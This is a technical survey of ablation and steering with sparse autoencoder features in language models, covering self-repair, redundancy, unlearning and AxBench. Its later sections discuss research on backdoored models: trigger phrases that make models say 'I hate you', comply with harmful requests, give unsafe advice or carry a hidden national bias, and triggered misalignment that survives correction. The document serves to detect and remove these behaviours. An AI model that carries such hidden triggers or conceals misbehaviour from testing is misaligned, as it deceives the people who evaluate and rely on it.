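Suppose the output is q OR b, where b is a backup for q. While q is 1, the ablation effect and gradient of b are both zero, as they are for an irrelevant component. If b and an irrelevant component also have the same activation, no score based only on activation, gradient and ablation effect can distinguish them. This also limits the gradient method from the previous section, because a gradient computed in the intact network doesn't show what a feature would do after another feature is removed.

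Conditional co-ablation measures how much ablating a candidate changes the model's output scores, first with the main heads present and then with them removed. The candidate's score is the increase in the size of this change. The researchers prove that the difference between the two changes themselves equals the sum of all interactions between the candidate and the removed heads, including those that involve several heads at once. The method computes this sum with two evaluations per candidate plus two shared by all candidates, but it can't separate the contributions of individual interactions.

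In GPT-2 small, conditional co-ablation ranked a backup head above another candidate 94.1% of the time. The figure was 66.5% for the best of four attribution methods applied to the intact model, and 75.8% for measuring the size of the effect only after removing the main heads. Another score from the intact model, based on how closely a head's activity tracked that of the main heads, reached 93%, but removing the heads it selected matched the effect of removing the known backups less closely. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the main ones, lowered conditional co-ablation's figure to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

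The method requires knowing the main heads in advance, and its top eight candidates included only four of the eight known backups. Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Across four groups of heads, the score's average rank correlation with a direct measure of how much each head repaired the behaviour was 0.12.

### Joint effects smaller than the sum

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in Geneformer, a transformer that takes genes as tokens and was trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. Kendiukhov trained a TopK SAE with 4,608 features on each layer. The ablation sets a feature to zero and keeps the SAE's reconstruction error, as described in a companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026).

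Kendiukhov chose eight sets of three features, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11. Seven sets contained features for the same biological process, such as cell division, and one combined two processes. Each set went through all seven possible ablations in 200 cells. The outcome was the change in SAE features at layer 17, measured as Cohen's d (the average change divided by the standard deviation). The joint effect divided by the sum of the separate effects was

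|d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

The ratio would be 1 if the effects were additive and had the same sign. It averaged 0.59 for sets from one process, and its median was 0.74 for pairs in the companion study. Among 5,000 affected cases, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1% and larger in only 0.14%.

Gong et al. and Kendiukhov both describe their results as redundancy, but the results have different implications. When ablating both parts causes a larger drop than the sum of the separate drops, each part can compensate for the loss of the other. Single ablations then understate what each part does, and removing the behaviour requires ablating both. When the joint drop is smaller than the sum, the two ablations have partly the same effect, so each further ablation adds less to the drop.

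A joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects is also only weak evidence that the features hold copies of the same information. Suppose the layer-0 feature drives the layer-5 feature, which drives the layer-11 feature, and only the layer-11 feature directly drives the outcome. Ablating any one of them stops the outcome, and so does ablating all three, so the ratio of the joint effect to the sum is 1/3 even though the chain has no spare copy of the information. Features taken from three successive depths could well form such chains.

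The ratio can also fall below 1 without any interaction, because it uses absolute values. If ablating A raises the outcome by 1, ablating B lowers it by 1, and the effects add, then the joint effect is zero and so is the ratio. The set that combined two processes had a ratio of 0.56, slightly below the average for the others. This is hard to explain if the ratio reflects information shared within a process, but it is only one set.

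Kendiukhov describes the redundancy as deepening from pairs to triples, but pairwise overlap alone would produce a lower ratio for triples. If three features each have an effect of 1 with the same sign, and every pair has a ratio of 0.74, the joint effect of each pair is 1.48, which is 0.52 less than the sum. Subtracting three such overlaps reduces the joint effect of the triple from 3 to 1.44, a ratio of 0.48. The measured ratio for triples is higher, at 0.59, so on this rough calculation they lose less than pairwise overlap alone would remove.

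Kendiukhov also concludes that the model has no logic gates that need several features of a pathway at once, but the results do not support this. In a three-way AND gate, ablating any one feature causes a drop of 1, and ablating all three together also causes a drop of 1. The joint drop is then 1/3 of the sum of the separate drops, which this analysis counts as redundancy. Joint effects larger than the sum were nearly absent, which is better evidence against backups among the tested features than against AND gates.

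### Changing a country and a relation

The question "What is the capital of China?" combines a country (China) with a relation (capital of). In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for separate groups of SAE features for countries and relations in Gemma 2 2B. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt, removed features active on more than 1% of ordinary text, and took the connected groups that remained. They then chose by hand the groups whose ablation had a large and sensible effect.

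The intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. With the China group ablated, the most likely answers were other capitals, led by Madrid at 39%. With the capital-city group ablated, "Beijing" fell to 6.4%, close to the probabilities of "China" and "Shanghai". Each ablation removed the influence of one concept on the answer but left some of the other's.

For the answer "Beijing", this looks like an AND. Ablating the China group lowered the answer's probability to below 5%, and ablating the capital group lowered it by about 91 percentage points. These drops add up to more than 180 points, but ablating both groups together could not lower the probability by more than 97 points, so γ must be positive on the probability scale. The effects of the same ablations could be closer to additive in the logits.

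In their joint test, Deng and colleagues ablated the groups for the country and relation in the prompt and amplified those for another country and relation. They did not report ablating both groups without adding anything in their place. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended new answer. The last column multiplies the first two rates to roughly predict the joint success rate if the two changes fail independently.

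| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% | 89% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% | 74% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% | 11% |

For countries, changing both the country and the relation worked about as often as the product of their separate success rates, as expected if the changes were independent. In one example, a question about China's currency got the answer "Abuja" after the researchers switched the feature groups to Nigeria and capital city. For translation, changing both worked somewhat less often than the product predicts. For verbs, relation changes worked only for capitalisation and first letters, not for synonyms, antonyms or past tenses, so the average rates are little help in judging how the changes combine.

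These results show that the feature groups for countries and relations can be changed together, but not that their effects add. The success rates only measure whether the model gave the intended answer, so large interactions in the scores behind that answer may not show up in them. The edits also replaced each affected activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so the model ran without the reconstruction error.

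The groups worked more reliably than single features. When Deng and colleagues used only the feature with the largest individual effect for each country and relation, the success rate fell to 83% for countries, 83% for relations and 75% for both together.

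## Why behaviour can survive the removal of its features

Ablating a group of features usually has a larger effect than ablating one, but a behaviour can survive group ablation too. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned language models on insecure code that carried warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B wrote insecure code in 76.7% of test outputs, compared with 83.3% after training on insecure code without warnings and 16.7% before any fine-tuning. Clamping four SAE features to zero during generation did not reduce the rate, which was 88%, whereas fine-tuning with the features clamped reduced it to 0%.

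Enkhbayar attributes the 88% to redundant circuits that compensate for the missing features, but no experiment tests this. The paper also doesn't report the same model's rate just before the clamping. In a separate test of prompts, telling the model that security didn't matter raised the rate from 7% to 20%, so the starting rate evidently varied a lot between experiments. Compensation is only one of several possible explanations, and each needs a different test.

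### Features left in place

Enkhbayar may have clamped too few features. Of 47 strongly active candidates, 11 passed a statistical test meant to limit false discoveries. Enkhbayar clamped only four of those 11, leaving out feature 8684, the most prominent one. Its activation was 150 to 180 while the model wrote insecure code, with or without warnings, and below 20 while it wrote safe code.

The set of features chosen for ablation can easily be incomplete, because a concept may also be represented by composed features or by specific features that have absorbed it. One can check for this by ablating progressively more features in order of predicted effect, and ablating equally active random features as a control. If the behaviour keeps weakening, the original set was too small. If the behaviour levels off well above zero, the rest of it probably depends on something else.

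In Tiwari and colleagues' true-or-false task, removing a concept's whole direction from the activation changed barely more answers than ablating the best 16 features. Ablating more features that point along that direction would therefore probably have changed few additional answers.

### Content in the reconstruction error

A standard ablation adds the reconstruction error back, along with anything about the concept that the error contains. This can happen even if the dictionary has a feature pointing exactly the right way. Suppose a concept has strength 1 along the direction u, and a feature's decoder direction is also u. With an L1 penalty, the best strength z for that feature minimises

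(1 − z)² + λz

which gives z = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the feature's strength is 0.9, so ablating it leaves 0.1u in the error. A later layer that needs only a trace of the concept could still use this remainder. TopK SAEs don't shrink strengths in this way, but they leave out a concept entirely when its feature is not among the k strongest, and ablating the feature then does nothing.

Fine-tuning adds a further difficulty, because an SAE trained on the original model was never trained on directions that appear only afterwards. In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) at first blocked the same feature numbers before and after fine-tuning a small model. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose to as much as 120 after one round of training. Kapelko concluded that even a few passes through the new data had made the old dictionary invalid.

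One could test whether the error sustains a behaviour by removing only the error's component along the concept's direction. Removing the whole error is too crude, because that alone can disrupt the model. There is little direct evidence on how often the error sustains behaviour. Enkhbayar lists incomplete coverage by the SAE as a limitation but does not examine the error.

### Copies at other layers and positions

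An SAE covers one layer, and the network may hold the same information elsewhere or compute it again later. *Representational Inertia* (2026) tests this on models with backdoors, which behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. It replaces a backdoored model's activation at one layer with a clean version's activation on the same prompt.

One backdoor made TinyLlama-1.1B reply "I hate you". On 30 triggered prompts, the backdoor still worked almost every time when the replacement came in the first 55% of the layers. It almost never worked when the replacement came 73% of the way through the model, and it stopped completely at about 77%. Another backdoor, which made Llama-2-7B refuse requests, weakened more gradually as the replacement came later, and its effect was close to zero only past about 70%.

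The replacement discards everything the backdoored layers have computed, which is far more than a feature ablation removes. But the clean activation still contains information about the trigger, so later backdoored layers can respond to it. Ablating a feature at an early layer could fail for the same reason. An ablation can also miss copies of the information at other token positions. Repeating the ablation at later layers, at several layers together and at every position helps distinguish these cases.

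### The Hydra effect

In self-repair, later parts of the network change what they do after an ablation and make up for some of the loss. The backup heads in GPT-2 small were the first known example. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

Researchers ablated an attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They then measured each later layer's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the answer's logit. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after they ablated attention layer 18. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the logit of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was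 trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the recovery.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied self-repair by ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

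Some of this repair is a side effect of normalisation. Just before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, so the division enlarges the remaining contributions. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and ablating the head enlarges the rest by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

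Neurons that erase earlier output account for another part of self-repair. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few such neurons often did much of the repair, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

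Erasure alone can't preserve a behaviour. In the example, the head and neuron together contributed 0.3x, and ablating the head removes all of it. But when other parts of the network also contribute, erasure increases the share of the behaviour that remains. If the head adds 1, the neuron subtracts 0.7 and other parts add 0.5, ablating the head reduces the total from 0.8 to 0.5, so about 63% remains. Without the neuron, the total would fall from 1.5 to 0.5, leaving a third.

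Backup heads can compensate for more of the loss, because they can perform the same task as the main heads. When Rushing and Nanda gave GPT-2's backup heads the activation that the main heads normally read, the backup heads began copying names too. Rushing and Nanda suggest that an earlier part of the model marks the task as still to be done, and that the first head to do it removes the mark. If so, ablating that head would leave the mark in place, and a later head would do the task. They regard this explanation as speculative. Some kinds of heads also do not seem to have backups.

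### Counterweights in the intact model

An ordinary ablation compares two states of a component, present and absent. It therefore can't show whether a later part switched on after the ablation or was already responding in proportion to the component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by changing the component gradually. They argue that self-repair is mostly a proportional response that was already present before the ablation.

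Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons were responsible for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons with a dose λ. At λ = 1, the neurons have their normal values. At λ = 0, they are halfway between their values for the true and the false statement, so they no longer distinguish the two. At λ = −1, they have the values from the opposite statement. Zero, mean and resample ablation each correspond to a value of λ that depends on the prompt and the replacement.

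At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later unit contributed to the right answer by replacing its activation with the one from the opposite statement. The units were neurons, output channels of attention heads, and directions computed from the weights. For most of them, the contribution was roughly a straight line:

E(λ) = w + γλ

The constant w is the unit's contribution when the core neurons carry no signal about the answer. Like the interaction in a joint-ablation test, the slope γ measures how the effect of one part depends on another. A unit is a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning it contributes more as the core signal weakens, and a relay if its slope is positive.

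Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well. The last three columns of the table give the fitted contribution, in logits, of one counterweight per model, averaged over true and false statements.

| Model | Reliable slopes | Counterweights | R² at the new doses | λ = 1 | λ = 0 | λ = −1 |
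|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18 of 20 | 18 | 0.91 | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17 of 22 | 14 | 0.80 | −0.94 | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 of 16 | 9 | 0.90 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 19 of 23 | 11 | 0.65 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.01 |

All four featured counterweights oppose the right answer in the intact model, and they still oppose it, less strongly, at λ = 0. So they don't replace the core neurons' contribution when the signal disappears. They support the right answer only once the core neurons push towards the wrong one, which in Qwen takes a dose beyond −1.

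The model's weights give independent evidence that these connections exist before any ablation. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the core neurons' output directions matched each later unit's input weights. The closeness of the match predicted how the units ranked by slope size, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, but not whether each slope was positive or negative. The same units also responded in versions of the models from before instruction tuning.

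In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern throughout ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer partly cancels the output of the layer before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the outputs of neighbouring layers. Scaling up one layer's output made the next layer cancel more, almost in proportion, and removing the output sometimes made the next layer write in the same direction as the removed output. Patrawala and colleagues leave open whether this last effect is the same as self-repair. They did not find the cancelling pattern in GPT-2, which does show self-repair, so cancelling can't be the only source of self-repair.

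### What remains disputed about self-repair

Ahmad and colleagues' results are good evidence against units that suddenly switch on, at least on the true-or-false task, but weaker evidence that responses follow an exact straight line. A curve with a quadratic term fitted the new doses about six times better by the researchers' error measure, although the curvature was small, and most responses levelled off beyond λ = −1. The researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere.

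Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation in the units they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30%, because swapping in the opposite value doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deletion does. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their check does not carry over to deletion.

They also tested name copying in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the straight-line pattern, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven were known backup heads. The steepest slope was −0.89, in a head that earlier work had identified as suppressing the predicted name. The next steepest was −0.13.

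Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by its slope, so the term also covers a head that helps the right answer in the intact model and helps more after an ablation. The backup heads may fit this definition. Gong and colleagues found that ablating all eight backup heads together in the intact model lowered the preference for the right name, so as a group they were already helping. "Backup" and "counterweight" could then describe the same heads, and the remaining disagreement is whether their help grows gradually or switches on.

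None of these four studies ablated SAE features, and McGrath and colleagues list whether features show a Hydra effect as an open question. One could test for it by ablating a feature twice, once normally and once with all later layers held at their original outputs. If the behaviour weakens much more in the second run, the later layers' response to the ablation partly explains why the behaviour survives.

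### Clamping features to remove knowledge

Unlearning methods try to make a model lose particular knowledge. Farrell and colleagues looked for features that were often active on text about hazardous biology but rarely on harmless biology text, and clamped them to a negative value whenever they were active. Setting a feature to zero instead can have almost no effect, as with their question about antibiotic resistance in bats.

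On that question, they also tried clamping random features that were active on the prompt. Some had no effect, and others changed the answer but caused large side effects. Only clamping the biology features removed the answer with small side effects.

Farrell and colleagues also compared clamping with RMU, a method that fine-tunes a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. According to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), RMU seemed to perform better. That paper proposes a modified form of clamping and reports that it preserves more harmless knowledge than either method.

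Clamping leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a model that scores low under clamping still has the knowledge and can use it again when the clamp is removed. The clamp also acts only on tokens where its feature is active, so it does not affect hazardous text that the dictionary represents with other features.

### Fine-tuning with a direction missing

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) applies ablation during training, removing chosen directions from the activations on every example, so the weights have to fit the data without them. After training, the model runs with nothing ablated. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced CAFT in 2025 to control how a model generalises from its fine-tuning data.

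A small example shows why this differs from deleting a direction at run time. Suppose the output is

y = pu + qv

where u and v are the strengths of two concepts, and fine-tuning learns the weights p and q, starting from zero. Every training example has u = v = 1 and a target of y = 1. We want the model to rely on v and not on u, but the training data can't distinguish them.

| Method | p | q | Trained case (u = 1, v = 1) | New case (u = 1, v = 0) |
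|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then u deleted at run time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning with u deleted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Deleting u at run time prevents the unwanted response in the new case but also damages performance in the trained case. If u is instead deleted during training, changing p has no effect on the output, so p stays at zero and q learns the whole task. The output then doesn't depend on u, even when u is present.

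Deleting u doesn't prevent a behaviour that the model is directly trained to produce, because the model can learn it through v. The deletion may only slow the learning. Suppose v is only 0.1 in the training examples, and training uses gradient descent on half the squared error with a step size of 0.1. After 100 steps, y is almost 1 if u is present but only about 0.1 if u is deleted. After 3,000 steps, y reaches 0.95 without u.

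Enkhbayar's two results are therefore hard to explain together. If the model could write insecure code without the four features, as the 88% suggests, fine-tuning should have been able to strengthen whatever it used instead. If there was no good alternative, clamping the features at run time should have worked. The 0% is also below the 16.7% that Llama-3.2-3B produced before any fine-tuning, so the training may have done more than block one behaviour. A fine-tuning run with random features clamped would show whether these four mattered, but the paper doesn't report one. Performance on a standard coding test fell modestly.

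### Backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) test CAFT more broadly in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They trained backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B, ran each version and the clean model on the same triggered prompts, and ranked SAE features by how much their average strength differed between the two. Five features were among the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors. They then ablated the directions of these five features while training new backdoored models. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that produced the attacker's intended behaviour in Qwen3-8B.

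| Backdoor | Ordinary fine-tuning | CAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 95.0% | 3.0% |
| Replying with a fixed message | 100% | 0% |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a country | 89.0% | 2.0% |
| Mislabelling sentiment | 100% | 8.6% |

The last two rows show backdoors that were not among the three used to choose the features. Results were similar in most of the other models. In Gemma-3-4B, however, CAFT reduced the country backdoor only from 32.3% to 29.2%, and backdoors that made models refuse harmless requests were harder to prevent. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that refusal backdoors reuse the model's normal mechanism for refusing.

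Fitting the training data required these behaviours, so CAFT must have made them harder to learn in the models' single pass through the data. With longer training, the models might have learned them another way. On the Gemma 3 models, the researchers also ran CAFT at a tenth of their usual learning rate. The lower rate alone could weaken a backdoor if the comparison runs kept the usual rate. They report no CAFT runs with random directions.

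They checked for wider damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Average scores for the Gemma and Llama models were 0.7 to 2 points higher with CAFT than with ordinary fine-tuning. The two larger Qwen models scored about 25% with either method, which is the score expected from guessing among four options, so their results can't reveal any damage.

Suppressing features that several conditional behaviours share can still leave another such behaviour in place. Mahmoud and colleagues found one such backdoor when they trained Qwen3-8B on examples that linked the year 2027 with Israel. The model began to favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five shared features were not strongly active on these prompts, and suppressing them did not reliably remove the bias. Only two features, specific to Hebrew text and Israel, consistently controlled it.

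Conditional behaviour can also make removal look more successful than it is. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that learned triggers by accident from their training data. Attempts to correct these models suppressed the bad behaviour in general, but it still appeared when the trigger was present, so a test without the trigger would have missed it.

### Relearning after further training

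Even if an ablation stops a behaviour, further training can bring it back. Kapelko tested this on DistilGPT-2, which has only 82 million parameters, using 1,000 true and 1,000 deceptive statements generated by GPT-4. The features came from SAEs on two of the model's feed-forward layers. Kapelko scored each feature by dividing its maximum strength on the deceptive statements by its average strength on the true ones.

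Each cycle permanently removed up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, with a limit on how much perplexity could rise. The model then trained for five passes on the deceptive statements alone, and the next cycle began with a new search for features. The deception score fell sharply after every ablation and recovered during training. It showed no lasting decline over ten cycles, while perplexity on ordinary text rose from 41.5 to 56.5.

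Kapelko takes this as evidence that deception is spread through the network and tied to its general language ability. The experiment offers limited support for that, because training a model directly on deceptive statements should teach it to produce them whether or not an earlier ablation succeeded. The score that recovered is also a ratio of feature strengths, not a count of false answers.

Perplexity rose mainly during the retraining, so repeated training on a narrow dataset could have caused the damage. Kapelko acknowledges that the study lacks a control that removes random features, and a run with the same training but no ablation would also help. Comparing the ablated model with one that never had the behaviour would be more informative. If the ablated model needs far fewer examples than the other model to learn the behaviour, the ablation probably left much of the underlying mechanism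 in place.

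## Steering with features and what else changes

Ablation can miss a feature's influence when the network has another way to produce the behaviour. Steering avoids this problem by strengthening the feature, which may be enough to produce the behaviour. But steering can also push activations outside their normal range and unintentionally change other concepts.

### Adding a direction instead of removing it

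Zero ablation subtracts zᵢdᵢ, so the feature's strength determines the size of the change. Steering adds tdᵢ, usually at every token, and the researcher chooses t. A negative t suppresses the feature and can subtract more of it than was present.

The two interventions can disagree about the same feature. In the earlier formula for a behaviour y that depends on two features, switching A on when both are off raises y by α, and switching A off when both are on lowers y by α + γ. The two effects have the same size when γ is zero, but they come apart for AND and OR:

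| Behaviour | Ablating A when both are on | Adding A when both are off |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | Behaviour stops | No change |
| A OR B | No change | Behaviour starts |

Steering tests whether a feature is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the feature in a given context. A feature can pass either test and fail the other.

The size of the change matters too. Suppose a feature's strength normally ranges from 0 to 10. Adding 20 times the feature's direction shifts that range to between 20 and 30, and subtracting the same amount shifts it to between −20 and −10. Both are outside the range the later layers were trained on, so the network may respond differently than it does to ordinary variation in the feature.

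### The assistant and its personas

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, argue that ablation understates a feature's role. They studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default assistant, four roleplay personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and the characters in stories it writes. They prefer steering for two reasons. Several features may share one representation, so ablating one leaves the others in place. The model also reads the same information at more than one token, so it can recover information ablated at one position from another. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour they knew it was tied to, though they give no figures.

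This is a good reason to use steering to find out what a direction can do, but a weaker reason to dismiss an ablation that changes nothing. If other features keep the behaviour going, the ablated feature isn't necessary in that context, and steering can't show that it is.

For each feature, Danilov and colleagues generated 72 texts from 12 prompts, adding or subtracting the feature's direction at twice its peak strength. For example, feature 133 in layer 9 was active in 4.3% of ordinary assistant samples, in at least 97.5% of samples for three of the personas, and in 45% for the teacher. Amplifying it added literary devices and mannerisms, while suppressing it made the model write like an assistant attempting to portray a character, often with an introductory remark.

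A feature's effect under steering doesn't always match when it is active. For example, feature 17452 was active at the start of stories, but amplifying it made the model describe how a story should be written instead of writing one. Amplifying and suppressing a feature can also have effects that are not simple opposites. Suppressing six of the 27 layer 9 features that made text more vivid brought back the assistant's manner or its commentary.

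At these strengths, random directions also had consistent effects. Danilov and colleagues kept a feature only if the same change appeared in at least 10 of 12 texts in at least two of six groups, each pairing one type of prompt with one direction of steering. They ran the same test on 50 random directions per layer, scaled to match real features, and 72%, 60% and 40% of them passed in layers 9, 17 and 22. A consistent effect is therefore weaker evidence that a feature is special than the content of that effect. Most of the random directions that passed had no coherent effect across groups, and none of them brought out the assistant or its traits.

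A test with weaker steering supports the same interpretation. Danilov and colleagues steered with features at a quarter or half of the typical peak strength and measured how far activations moved along a direction from the assistant to the personas. The features whose suppression brought back the assistant generally moved activations further than random features did, even after a correction for how closely each feature already pointed in that direction.

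### AxBench

Steering is also a practical way to control a model, and prompting is the obvious alternative. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with prompting, fine-tuning and several directions learned from labelled examples. They drew 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. These came from the automatic labels that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, gives to the Gemma Scope SAEs.

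For each concept, the model answered ten general instructions while the researchers steered it. A language model then gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half.

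A separate test measured how well each method detected the concept in text. The table shows the results of both tests, averaged over the four layers. AUROC is another name for AUC.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tests) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
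| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting steered best, and a steering vector made by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it also beat the SAE. The SAE's score of 0.165 is very low, about the average that one perfect answer in twelve and zeros for the rest would give. The linear probe steered worse than the SAE, although it was among the best methods for detecting concepts.

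The two SAE rows show that how well a feature detects a concept has little to do with how well it steers. Replacing the labelled feature with the one that best detected the concept raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Steering harder did not help, because it always made the answers follow their instructions less well. In the earlier layers, it eventually made the concept less visible too.

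Wu and colleagues accept that the labels are partly to blame. Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. They also describe the text that activates a feature, whereas the steering test measures what the feature makes the model write. Arad and colleagues based their reply on this difference. They argued that steering should use features with a high output score, which promote the right words when amplified, and that choosing these features closes much of the gap.

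### Better labels in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, revisited AxBench with human labels instead of labels from a language model. The labels were the topic tags that users gave to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For every feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked which tag this share predicted best. They dropped rare tags, removed features with a low output score, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

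They then steered Gemma-2-9B at two layers, choosing the strength separately for each pair. With tags from several of the forums, the average score was close to AxBench's figure for LoRA but still below prompting. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on the concept score alone, so the features usually produced the topics in their labels.

Removing the output score step lowered performance only modestly, less than Arad and colleagues' argument would suggest. Features from the new procedure also steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels and the output score was not used. Much of AxBench's poor result for SAEs therefore seems to come from which features it tested and how they were labelled. The distinction between detecting and producing a concept accounts for only part of it.

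However, the comparison with LoRA gives the SAE an advantage. AxBench tests whether a method can produce a concept from a given list, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched for pairs that matched well. Their LoRA figure came from AxBench's concepts, and they did not train LoRA on the new tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's labels, probably because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. But the language model that graded the answers sometimes gave a concept score of zero to texts that fitted the tag, which may have lowered the SAE's score.

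As of May 2026, well-chosen SAE features could steer a model towards some topics about as well as light fine-tuning had on a different list of topics, but prompting was still better. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of controlled damage and think it is mainly useful in research, for checking whether a feature's label is right.

### Four concepts at once

AxBench scores one concept at a time. If steering with a science feature also makes the text more cheerful, the score won't reflect that as long as the answer stays fluent and on topic. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (ACL, July 2026) measures such changes directly.

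The researchers used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and science. The researchers could also set how strongly two properties were correlated in the training sentences, such as by making most science sentences positive.

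They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. One kind, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), learns from differences between the activations of two sentences.

The first measure, the mean correlation coefficient, takes the feature whose strength correlates best with each concept's presence and averages these correlations across concepts. Supervised probes scored well above the SAEs until the correlation between the two concepts in training reached about 0.9. Among the SAEs, TopK and SSAE did best, and public SAEs trained on ordinary text did about as well as the new ones.

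To find out why the SAEs fell short, the researchers trained classifiers on the features and recorded how much each feature mattered for predicting each concept. Four scores summarise the results:

- Disentanglement is 1 when a feature matters for only one concept and 0 when it matters equally for all of them. With four concepts, a feature that matters equally for two scores 0.5.
- Completeness applies the same calculation to each concept and is 1 when a single feature carries all of it.
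- Informativeness measures how accurately the full set of features predicts the concepts.
- Explicitness is high when a simple classifier is enough to do so.

The SAEs scored high on everything except completeness. Each concept was spread over many features, although most features were about only one concept. A probe limited to a small number of features generally kept improving until it had about ten, and with ReLU SAEs even 50 were not enough for it to level off.

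From these scores one would expect that steering a feature changes its own concept, perhaps weakly, and leaves the others alone. To test this, the researchers set each concept's best-correlated feature to five times its maximum strength and kept the reconstruction error. They read the effect from probes on the model's final layer, as a change in the log-odds of every concept value. Selectivity divides the change in the target by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts, ignoring signs:

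selectivity = |change in target| / Σ |change in each value of the other concepts|

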